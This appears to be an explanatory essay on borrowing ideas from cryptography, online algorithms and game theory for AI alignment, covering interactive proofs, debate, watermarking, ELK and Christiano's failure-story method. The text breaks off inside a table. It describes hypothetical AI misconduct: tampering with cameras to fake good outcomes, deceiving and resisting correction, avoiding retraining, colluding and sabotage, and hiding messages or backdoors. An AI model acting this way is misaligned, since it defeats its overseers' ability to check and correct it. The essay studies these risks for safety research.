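# Cryptography, online algorithms and algorithmic game theory as sources of ideas for AI alignment

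## What the three fields study and why alignment researchers turned to them

Cryptography, online algorithms and algorithmic game theory are branches of theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently. Each deals with something that the designer of a system cannot trust. Cryptographers plan for an attacker, people who study online algorithms plan for a future that may turn out as badly as possible, and algorithmic game theorists plan for participants who will lie if lying benefits them. All three fields seek worst-case guarantees, which hold for every input or opponent the model allows, not only for typical ones.

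AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend, including when they cannot check everything it does. Most developers of language models work on it by fine-tuning, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, identifies two weaknesses in this method. First, training examples determine a model's behaviour only on the inputs they contain, because infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but differ elsewhere. Second, people cannot reliably judge everything a model might do, and judging gets harder as tasks get longer and more difficult. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard or too long for the supervisor to check directly.

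Progress on these problems has come mostly from experiment. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two years on leave at OpenAI working on alignment. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a 2025 talk, he gives the experimenters full credit but worries that ideas supported only by past success will stop working against a system far more capable than those they were tested on. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he recalls that when he joined OpenAI in 2022, Ilya Sutskever and others argued to him that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough when safety is the concern, and that one starts to care about what one can prove.

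### Cryptography

Cryptographers begin by defining the adversary as any algorithm, including ones that nobody has invented yet, that stays within stated limits on its running time and the information it receives. A security definition then turns a vague goal, such as "nobody should learn anything from the encrypted message", into a game with a winning condition. In the standard game for encryption, the adversary chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, chosen by a coin flip, and guesses which message was encrypted. Blind guessing wins with probability 1/2, and the scheme is secure if every allowed adversary wins with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length.

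Nobody can test every algorithm, so the proof uses a reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem that researchers believe is hard. For a simple cipher, the whole argument takes only a paragraph.

Suppose that a generator G stretches a short random key k into a long string G(k), and that no efficient algorithm can tell such strings from truly random ones. To encrypt a message, we flip its bits wherever G(k) has a 1. Suppose also that an efficient adversary wins the guessing game with probability 1/2 + ε. We can then use the adversary to test whether a string z is truly random or came from G. We choose one of the adversary's two messages by coin flip, encrypt it with z in place of G(k), and give the adversary the result. If z is truly random, the result is random too, whichever message we chose, so the adversary guesses right with probability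 exactly 1/2. If z came from G, it guesses right with probability 1/2 + ε. This difference lets us distinguish G's output from random strings, which contradicts the assumption about G unless ε is negligible.

The theorem depends on the assumption about G, and it covers only attackers who play the game as defined. It does not cover an attacker who works out the key from the chip's power consumption.

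Interactive proofs developed alongside cryptography and apply more directly to AI. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier checks it by asking questions. A good protocol has completeness (the prover can convince the verifier of true claims) and soundness (the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover does).

The textbook example concerns graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one produces the other. A prover who wants to show that two graphs are isomorphic can simply exhibit the relabelling. For the opposite claim, that no relabelling works, nobody knows a short certificate that exists for every such pair. A conversation will do instead:

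1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by coin flip, shuffles its labels at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
2. The prover answers which of the two graphs it came from.
3. They repeat this with fresh coins and fresh shuffles, and the verifier accepts only if every answer is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always tell which one the verifier shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of the first looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the second, so the prover can only guess, and passes each round with probability 1/2. After twenty rounds, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is below one in a million. The verifier never has to solve the graph problem itself, and the soundness argument holds however intelligent the prover is, provided the verifier keeps its coin flips secret.

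Scalable oversight clearly resembles this setup. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the oversight problem as one in which a trusted verifier with limited computing power learns to solve tasks by interacting with a stronger prover that it does not trust. Proposals to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge start from the same picture. Complexity theory also has much stronger results than the graph example. IP = PSPACE, one of the best known, shows that conversations between such a verifier and prover can settle any question that a computer can decide using a polynomial amount of memory.

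Aaronson points out that all these theorems presuppose a mathematical statement for the verifier to check, and nobody has one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suggests that writing it down may be about 90% of the problem. What it means for two graphs not to be isomorphic can be defined in one line, but there is no such definition of a safe research plan, so a human has to judge whether the plan is safe.

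### Online algorithms

An online algorithm must act on each piece of input as it arrives, before the rest is available. Researchers analyze it by assuming that an opponent chooses the input.

Ski rental is the standard small example. Renting skis costs 1 a day, buying them costs 10, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew would rent throughout if the season lasted fewer than ten days and otherwise buy at the start, so the best possible cost is the number of days or 10, whichever is smaller. The competitive ratio of a rule is the worst-case ratio between its cost and this best cost. For a rule that buys on a particular day, the worst season ends on the day of the purchase.

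| Day of purchase | Cost if the season ends that day | Best cost with full knowledge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

Renting nine times and buying on the tenth day therefore costs 19 in the worst case, when the best choice in hindsight would have cost 10. That ratio of 1.9 is lower than the worst-case ratio for buying on any other fixed day, and if the skier never buys, the ratio has no upper limit. The rule is appealing because it needs no weather forecast or probabilities, so a bad forecast can't make it worse.

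Regret is the other yardstick, and it suits problems where a learner makes the same kind of choice again and again. In each of T rounds the learner picks one of N options, such as which of N forecasters to follow, and then sees what every option would have cost. Its regret is its own total loss minus the total loss of the best single option, judged afterwards:

Regret = (sum of the learner's losses) − (smallest total loss of any one fixed option).

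If the learner makes 30 mistakes in 100 days and the best forecaster makes 22, the regret is 8. This benchmark is less demanding than the one in ski rental because it uses the same option throughout and can't switch using hindsight.

In exchange, the guarantees are strong. One well-known method gives every forecaster a weight, multiplies it by a factor below 1 after each error, and in each round follows one forecaster chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. With N forecasters, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2) for any sequence of losses an opponent fixes in advance. For ten forecasters and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 107, or roughly 0.011 per round, and the per-round bound goes to zero as T grows.

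A learner with low regret can still fail in two ways. If all ten forecasters are bad, it will be about as bad as the best of them. The guarantee also covers only the total over all rounds, so a learner can have low regret over 10,000 rounds and still make its one mistake in the round that matters most. UK AISI makes this second point about continually training a model on the inputs it meets in use. Such training keeps the average error down, but single errors can still occur, and in a high-stakes setting one may be enough to cause serious harm.

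### Algorithmic game theory

In algorithmic game theory, the untrusted party has interests of its own and knows things the designer doesn't. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an outcome, often including payments. Mechanism design means choosing the rules so that self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants. The rules are incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully.

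Suppose two bidders in an auction value a painting at 10 and 7. If the winner pays her own bid, the first bidder has a reason to bid less than 10, closer to 7, and the seller no longer learns what each bidder thinks the painting is worth. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

She can't improve on that by lying. If she bid 8 or 50, she would still win and pay 7, and if she bid 6, she would lose the painting and the gain of 3. The other bidder could win by bidding 11, but he would then pay 10 for something he values at 7. Neither bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever the other bids, because a person's own bid decides only whether they win and the other bid sets the price.

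The field is called "algorithmic" because computer scientists added to this older branch of economics limits on computation and worst-case ratios like the one for ski rental. One such ratio, distortion, measures how much average welfare a voting rule can lose because it has only limited data about preferences. Distortion has become relevant to AI systems that learn from human ratings.

Honest bidding in a second-price auction depends on bidders caring about money in the assumed way, not colluding, and keeping the same values while the auction runs. AI systems make all of these conditions less safe to assume. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* collects several examples. Economists normally take the informed party's preferences as given, but a developer can change an AI system's preferences through training in response to what it did before, and a system that knows this may act to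 avoid the change. AI systems may also be able to show each other parts of their code, which would make promises between them more credible and collusion easier.

The clearest of the examples is a theorem that the economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015. It shows that an employer who doesn't know everything an employee might do can get the best guaranteed result from a linear contract, which pays the employee a fixed share of the output. The designer of an AI system also doesn't know every action open to the system. But the proof assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. Researchers can't assume this about a powerful AI system, so AISI poses as an open problem a version that allows for such harm, with a trade-off between its probability and the usefulness of the model.

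### Good practice or applicable theorems

In a 2021 online Q&A, a reader asked Paul Christiano, who had recently founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which part of theoretical computer science he expected to be particularly useful for alignment. Christiano answered that learning theory was "definitely" the most relevant. He added that any area where people design and analyse algorithms is useful practice, especially if they have to work with fuzzy definitions or formalise an intuitive problem. He thought cryptography, online algorithms and algorithmic game theory were particularly good for this. But he thought such practice gave "much less bang for your buck" than learning theory, especially for someone who only studies the field and does no research in it.

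This is a modest claim about training people. A cryptographer learns to distrust a definition until somebody has tried to break it. That habit would be useful even if no theorem about ciphers applied to a neural network. Christiano's own method at the time showed much of the same habit, since he would propose an algorithm and then look for a story in which it fails. But the value of the habit is not evidence that the theorems themselves apply to AI systems. Determining whether a theorem applies requires checking each of its assumptions against the AI system.

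Others who work on alignment theory share Christiano's opinion of definitions. The founders of Resolution, a new nonprofit for theory-heavy alignment research, write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. UK AISI hopes for concepts that would do for AI security what entropy did for information theory. These are practitioners' judgements, and no measurement supports them. Christiano's ranking is also less clear-cut than it looks, because regret is as much a concept of learning theory as of online algorithms.

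Watermarking is a good example of a theorem that does carry over. At OpenAI, Aaronson devised a way to mark text from a language model so that someone with a secret key can recognise it later. A model gives each candidate i for the next word a probability pᵢ, and a separate step draws one at random. Aaronson replaced the random draw with a calculation. A pseudorandom function (a keyed relative of the generator G above) uses the preceding words to compute a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program picks the word with the largest value of rᵢ raised to the power 1/pᵢ. If the rᵢ were truly random, each word would still come up with probability exactly pᵢ, so the quality of the text doesn't suffer. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that those of the chosen words are closer to 1 than chance would explain.

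The cryptography works here because its assumptions hold: the drawing step is an ordinary program that the developer controls, and nobody has to know what happens inside the network. The scheme's limits are also familiar from cryptography. Aaronson concedes that a student can remove the watermark by asking for the essay in French and running it through a translation program. He would like to watermark the ideas themselves, so that the mark survives paraphrase, but says he doesn't know how to formalise this. OpenAI never deployed his scheme, partly because it feared losing customers, but Google DeepMind uses a very similar one called SynthID.

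In the comments under Aaronson's announcement of his research group, a reader named Mostafa Touny asked why proofs should contribute more to AI safety than engineering does. He worried that theoretical computer scientists were reshaping their field to look important next to the successes of practitioners. Aaronson replied that theory had created the whole foundation of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth investigating whether it could help with alignment. That seems right, but it doesn't justify much confidence that theory will help. Aaronson himself expects it to play a smaller part than experiment.

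### Who pays for the work and who does it

The largest public programme has been the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million that UK AISI launched in July 2025. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the field into eleven areas, from information theory to AI control (restricting and monitoring systems that may be misaligned). AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". Cryptography shares an area with information theory, and game theory shares one with economics. Computational complexity, which includes interactive proofs, has its own area. Online algorithms does not, but its ideas appear under learning theory, as questions about regret. The stated aim of UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* is to prove limits on what AI systems can hide, reveal or prove about their behaviour. This covers secret messages in a model's written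 reasoning and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a secret trigger sets off.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications for its alignment research grants, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners had by then raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

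One of the grants applies mechanism design directly to AI. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are studying rules and incentives for deployed AI systems, including "memory design". A developer can make an AI system forget, which no employer can do to an employee, and this may give economists new ways to shape behaviour. Another grant went to LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, like a prover and a verifier. Stanford University's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a third grant, which supports John Duchi and colleagues in working out what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

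When AISI announced the fund's awards in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. But a later version of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that applications are closed and that a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants.

Some of the people behind the fund have started a new organisation called Resolution. Its founding team includes AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, two members of the institute's alignment team, and researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its funding is far larger than the Alignment Project's. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is giving it $108 million outright and $52 million more that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution wants 40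 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and lists complexity theory and mechanism design among the areas that interest it. Its founders call their research a portfolio of bets, all of which could fail. They hope to prove guarantees under assumptions about the training process, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to push real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

Aaronson's group at UT Austin is much smaller and purely academic. He announced it in 2025, funded by a three-year grant, which he called large, from Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy. At that point he had two PhD students and several undergraduates working on the subject and was looking for postdocs. He wants the group to serve as a "consulting shop" to which alignment researchers can bring problems in theoretical computer science. Good problems are apparently scarce. After several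 years in the area, Aaronson says he still has no "systematic answer" to what theorists can contribute, only a collection of cases where their perspective has helped or might help.

A result he obtained with the undergraduate John Dunbar gives an idea of the scale of progress. Christiano had asked, in effect, whether an outrageous coincidence in a neural network must have an explanation that someone can check. Take a network that reads 2n bits and outputs n numbers. If the network is random, and each output is negative about half the time independently of the others, all n are negative on about 1/2ⁿ of inputs, or about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible inputs. It would be an outrageous coincidence for a network to have no such input. Christiano conjectures that there is always short evidence distinguishing such a network from a random one, and that an efficient verifier could check it. If all-negative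 outputs stand for catastrophic behaviour, this would be evidence that the catastrophe never happens.

Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture and has not settled it. He and Dunbar worked out when the question makes sense for random networks, since some give nearly the same output for every input. For networks exponentially wider than they are deep, they proved that the outputs on different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if and only if the activation function, the non-linear step that each neuron applies, averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not meet this condition, but it does once its average is subtracted.

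## Alignment research that copies the working method of cryptography

Christiano described his way of working in an essay of March 2021. He wanted to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most proposed safeguards depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what large neural networks learn and how they behave on unfamiliar inputs. Christiano looks instead for a training method that would work however those facts turn out. He proceeds in a loop:

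1. Propose a training algorithm.
2. Look for any plausible story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned system, or in which it is too costly to compete with unsafe alternatives.
3. Add detail to the story. If the details contradict each other or known facts about the world, drop the story.
4. If the story survives, repair the algorithm or discard it, and start again.

A story about how an algorithm could fail counts against the algorithm even if the story is unlikely. Christiano thinks this harsh standard can speed up the work, because inventing one failure is easier than predicting how an algorithm will usually behave. He adds an assumption about the world only when the stories against his algorithms contradict something he knows. One such assumption is the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly that people with aligned AI systems can copy any strategy an unaligned system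 might use to gain influence.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the goal has a familiar logical form: there is an algorithm that is safe in every plausible world. Researchers in programming languages handle such statements by keeping a list of test cases. They find a program that works on every listed case, search for a new case on which it fails, add that case and repeat. Software often does the searching and can sometimes prove that no failing case remains. In Christiano's version a person does the searching and may miss a case on which the algorithm fails.

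### Three proposals and the stories against them

Christiano's main example begins with an AI system that observes the world through cameras, acts through motors, and learns to predict what the cameras will record if it takes certain actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the plan with the best predicted rating.

If the system comes to understand the world better than the raters do, some plans will give it influence in ways that no rater would notice, and it could use that influence to tamper with the cameras. The faked footage can look better than any future that could really happen, so the search selects a plan that produces it. Christiano didn't know when this might happen, but he thought it pretty likely eventually.

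Iterated amplification tries to repair this by giving the raters AI assistants, which point out consequences of a plan that people would miss. In the story of how this could fail, training has compared a huge number of possible models of physics against a huge amount of video. The assistants can't split that work into pieces and redo it, because it is far more than they can do when answering a question. The resulting model also predicts things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. Developers who refuse to use these predictions fall behind their competitors. If they do use them, the system may find a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras, and the assistants can't detect it. Christiano thinks debate between AI systems could fail in the same way.

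His next proposal, imitative generalization, searches for a description of the world that people can understand with the help of assistants. In simplified form, it picks the description z with the highest score:

score(z) = log prior(z) + log P(data | z)

Here prior(z) measures how plausible people find z before they see the data, and P(data | z) is the probability they would assign to the data if they relied on z.

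This too has a failure story. Suppose the AI system has learned to simulate the world atom by atom, and can read the recorded video directly off the simulated computer that stores it. A description that lets people predict the video must then include all the facts about atoms. Say that this takes 1,000 bits and that each extra bit halves the prior. Another 50 bits would explain which atoms make up a person, but they would divide the prior by 2⁵⁰ without improving the prediction of the video. The search therefore leaves out this explanation, which people need to tell whether anyone is being harmed.

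Christiano then found a contradiction in this story, because no computer can run a complete atomic simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He could repair the story by supposing that the system reasons partly in shortcuts, as a real one would have to, but with concepts that are still lower-level than ours or merely foreign to us. The repaired story raised the same difficulty, so he counted it as a real objection to the simplest versions of imitative generalization.

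### The odds of success and the value of impossibility

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, but admitted that the estimate came from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He also gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on at the same time.

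Commenters objected strongly to Christiano's intuition that egregious misalignment is an extreme and somewhat strange failure. They replied that it is the normal result of optimizing hard for almost any goal. Christiano compared it to badly insecure software, which programmers also produce by default but which still results from avoidable mistakes. A critic answered that programmers know how to avoid the standard security holes, while nobody can yet write down a training method that avoids egregious misalignment. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, which assumes that a safe design exists.

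Christiano would also count a convincing argument for impossibility as a kind of success. In his experience, theorists surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. If every algorithm fails for the same reason, he would try to combine these failures into one simple case in which misalignment looks inevitable. That case would show which extra facts about the world any workable method must rely on. A commenter compared this to how Nancy Lynch, who studies distributed computing, works. She alternates between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists, because the task may turn out to be possible.

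### How stories became definitions in cryptography

Theorists normally work with precisely defined problems, so Christiano needed a precedent for starting from loose stories. He found one in the early days of modern cryptography, when, as he puts it, researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories only gradually became definitions such as semantic security.

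For example, in public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner of the matching secret key can decrypt it. We might first require that an eavesdropper can't recover the whole message, but that would still allow her to recover half of it. And if she already knows that the message is either "yes" or "no", she can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the one she intercepted. This attack works on any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way, so encryption has to involve fresh random choices.

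In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a definition that covers all such stories together. A scheme is semantically secure if anything an efficient eavesdropper can work out about a message from its encryption, she could have worked out almost as well without it. More exactly, for every efficient algorithm A there must be an efficient algorithm A′ such that, for every distribution of messages m and all functions f and h,

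Pr[A(E(m), |m|, h(m)) = f(m)] ≤ Pr[A′(|m|, h(m)) = f(m)] + a negligible amount.

E(m) is the encrypted message, |m| is its length, h(m) is what the eavesdropper already knows, and f(m) is the fact she wants. Both algorithms may use the public key. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely and the sender pads them to the same length, A′ is right at most half the time, so A can do only negligibly better than that. Against an eavesdropper, this definition is equivalent to the two-message guessing game described earlier.

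Nobody has found a comparable definition for alignment. Christiano expects that researchers are trying to identify a precise problem that they can't yet state, but the history of cryptography shows only that this kind of progress has happened once.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center applied the loop to a narrower problem in its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in December 2021. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through cameras. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show. Another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a thief has tampered with the cameras, the predictor may represent the theft internally while the video looks fine. Developers want the reporter to base its answers on that internal representation.

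People can train the reporter on cases where they know the right answer, but two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. One translates the predictor's knowledge into words, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. One proposal in the report was to penalize complicated reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are so foreign that translating them is more complicated than simulation.

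*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which grew out of long conversations with Christiano, describes most of the report's proposals as "potshots". The researchers had thought that one of them might work, but none did. They went on to toy cases small enough to write out in full. Let d mean that the diamond is present, and let hx and hy mean that someone has hacked camera x or camera y. Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked that camera:

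x = d OR hx
y = d OR hy

| Situation | Camera x | Camera y | d | x AND y | d AND no hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, no hacking | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond gone, camera x hacked | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Diamond gone, both hacked | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Diamond present, both hacked | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The last three columns show possible rules for the reporter. Reporting d is correct. Reporting "x AND y" means trusting the cameras, and it fails when a thief has hacked both. The third rule never reports a missing diamond as present, but it reports the diamond as missing whenever someone has hacked a camera. The essay leaves open whether that would be acceptable.

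If a single hack h always affects both cameras, the equations become x = d OR h and y = d OR h. Since d and h are interchangeable in these equations, no method that uses only the equations can tell the diamond from the hack. This is a small impossibility result of the kind Christiano wanted. A real predictor contains much more structure, so the real problem may still be solvable, but a solution must use some of that structure. The Center has since moved on to formal explanations of why a network behaves as it does.

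### What the failures of security proofs imply

A commenter said the analogy with cryptography had made them much more pessimistic, and asked why it hadn't had the same effect on Christiano. Cryptographers have precise definitions and proofs, and attackers still break systems that come with proofs. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if someone showed him cases where an analysis was wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But he believed that theorists can usually describe attacks that a proof doesn't cover, and that these gaps persist because people don't care much about security. He suggested SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers, as a test. He guessed that either somebody already knew of a material weakness in its security model or an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

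SSH's history supports him only in part. In 2002 cryptographers published a security proof for SSH's packet encryption. Seven years later Albrecht, Paterson and Watson published an attack on CBC mode, one of SSH's encryption modes, that also worked on the CBC variants the earlier paper had considered. SSH encrypts a packet's length in its first four bytes. The attacker copies an encrypted block from an old packet and sends it as the start of a new one. The server decrypts the block, reads its first four bytes as a length and waits for that much data. The attacker sends data a little at a time until the server reports an error, which reveals the length and lets the attacker calculate four bytes of the old message. The attack seldom succeeds, because the server rejects most lengths as implausible, but the proof was supposed to rule it out entirely.

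Callas (2017), in *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, traces the break to the proof's abstract description of a packet, which left out the packet's size. He compares the result to an unpickable lock in a glass door, through which a thief can see enough to copy the key. In 2010 Paterson and Watson proved another SSH mode secure in a wider model that lets the attacker deliver messages in pieces.

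Any network programmer knows that messages arrive in pieces, so the gap looks obvious now, as Christiano would expect. The slow response to the 2009 attack also fits his view that people give security a low priority. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, by Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, reports that scans begun in late 2015 found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still open to the attack. But seven years passed before anyone published the gap, and the people who did were specialists.

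Specialists also found the Terrapin attack in 2023, two years after Christiano made his guess. An attacker between the two computers inserts packets while they are setting up encryption, then deletes the same number from the start of the encrypted conversation, and neither computer detects the change. Miller's *SSH* lists several analyses and proofs from the years before the attack. So a modern version of SSH did have a serious weakness that only experts found. Even if theorists can list what a model leaves out, they can't easily tell which omission an attacker will be able to use.

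Cryptographers disagree about what to conclude from such cases. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, by Koblitz and Menezes, reviews fifteen years of their critiques, which cover inadequate definitions, badly described protocols and overlooked side channels such as a chip's power use. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, thinks cryptographers have become good at the mathematics and that the trouble comes from the software, hardware and people around it. *Provable Security in the Real World*, by Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), still gives proofs an important role in designing systems, even though two of the three had found the SSH attack.

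Oded Goldreich of the Weizmann Institute defends rigorous proof much more strongly. His *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), a reply to an article by Koblitz and Menezes, argues that a designer's intuition is a poor guide because attackers nearly always do something the designer didn't expect. He thinks the only assumptions anyone can justify about an attacker are about its computing power. This is a problem for Christiano's method, because his search ends when the designers can't think of another plausible failure story. Christiano doesn't treat that as proof of safety, though. He would next look for an argument that no failure story can exist, and then test the system on hostile inputs and under training conditions chosen to make it fail.

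Goldreich also gives a reason for optimism. Zero-knowledge proofs convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. He says cryptographers showed that these proofs exist for hard problems if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, although intuition suggests they can't exist. That assumption is simple enough for people to judge, whereas the strategy-stealing assumption is much harder to assess because it concerns politics and economics as well as computers.

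Christiano also doubted the analogy because a cryptographer has to withstand an adversary who already exists, while he hopes to avoid creating one. If he succeeds, nobody will be searching the design for gaps. But training is itself a search for whatever scores well, and in his first story it leads to the hacked cameras even though no adversary planned it. The record of security proofs is therefore still a reason to be less confident in an alignment argument made only on paper.

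### Why use theory, and what counts as plausible

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, defends borrowing from theoretical computer science because the usual ways of gaining knowledge work badly in alignment. Scientists test predictions against the thing they study, and engineers try a design and fix what breaks. Neither group can do this directly with AI systems that don't exist yet, and a first failure might be too dangerous to learn from. This argument weakens as the systems available for study become more capable. Shimi thinks theorists are unusually good at gaining knowledge when direct tests are impossible, though he doesn't reject experiments.

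One of Shimi's examples is the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems. It can take exponentially long in the worst case but runs quickly in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that small random changes to a hard input make it easy. Shimi sees a similar pattern in Nick Bostrom's claim that most goals would lead an AI system to seek resources and protect itself. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim by showing that when the outcomes a goal rewards are shuffled, most of the resulting goals favour such behaviour. Harmless goals exist, but like the hard inputs, they are rare and easily upset by small changes. Shimi notes that the theorem doesn't establish which goals people will give their systems.

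Shimi's other main example is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nobody has answered it, but theorists have proved that certain kinds of argument can't settle it. Shimi sees a similar role for Bostrom's thesis that an AI system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, which blocks the argument that a sufficiently intelligent system will behave well simply because it understands what people want. The comparison is loose because the barriers to resolving P versus NP are theorems, while Bostrom's thesis is a philosophical argument.

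The vagueness of "plausible" affects every step of Christiano's loop. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that it seems possible to reject any proposal on the grounds that developers can't fully control what a system learns or how it will act in new circumstances. Christiano answered that a story has to end with something bad happening, and that he keeps adding details about what the system learned and why it does harm. He can't specify a billion parameters, so after a limited number of additions he either finds a contradiction or accepts the story as plausible. Shah still didn't think he could apply the method himself, because it depended too much on Christiano's intuition.

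Christiano concedes that a theorist can specify a graph completely and that nobody can do this for a story about the world. He considers this a difference of degree, since theorists also sketch hard cases without writing out every detail. The toy cases with cameras and a diamond reduce the difference, but someone still has to judge whether they resemble a real AI system. Alignment researchers have no agreed way to settle a disagreement about whether a story is plausible, whereas cryptographers who disagree about whether a scheme is semantically secure can look for a proof or an attack.

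## Debate between two AI systems as an interactive proof

Three years before he described his search for failure stories, Christiano had helped to propose a safeguard modelled directly on interactive proofs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggest training two AI systems to argue against each other while a human decides who wins. The human is the verifier, and two competing provers take the place of the usual one. The rules are short:

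1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not every merit of each place. But each debater had a strong incentive to choose the best reply available, so the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, a beginner at Go who can't evaluate a single professional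 move can still count the score at the end and see who won.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

### A dispute over 1,024 numbers

The claim is easy to prove in some settings. Suppose a judge wants to know the sum of 1,024 numbers in a table but has time to look up only one of them. Alice says the total is 51,317, and Bob says she is wrong.

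To defend her total, Alice has to state the sum of each half of the table. The judge checks that her two figures add up to 51,317. If they do and the total is false, at least one of the figures must be false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then has to split that half the same way. If the true total is 51,310 and Alice has hidden her error in entry 700, the dispute runs as follows.

| Halvings so far | Entries in dispute | Alice's sum | True sum |
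|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | 51,317 | 51,310 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 25,487 | 25,480 |
| 2 | 513–768 | 12,912 | 12,905 |
| 5 | 673–704 | 1,605 | 1,598 |
| 9 | 699–700 | 104 | 97 |
| 10 | 700 | 49 | 42 |

After ten halvings the judge looks up entry 700, finds 42 and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done ten additions and one lookup. Spreading the error over many entries would not have helped Alice, because it would have given Bob more false figures to attack. If she had stated the true total, Bob would have lost, since every figure he attacked would have been correct. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below a huge limit, with the judge testing a single number at the end.

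The judge must be able to trust the lookup. A debate can't settle whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Bob also has to know which half's claimed total is false, so he has to add up the table. That is easy for 1,024 entries, but no computer could add up a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, even though the debate would need only 100 halvings.

### PSPACE and alternating moves

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. Time is not limited, so the computer may take exponentially many steps. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a turn-limited game such as Go, on a board of any size. Irving and colleagues prove that every question in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer if both sides play optimally.

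The judge H is an efficient program that reads a question q and some statements, then answers yes or no. Alice tries to get H to answer yes, and Bob tries to get it to answer no.

| Moves | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
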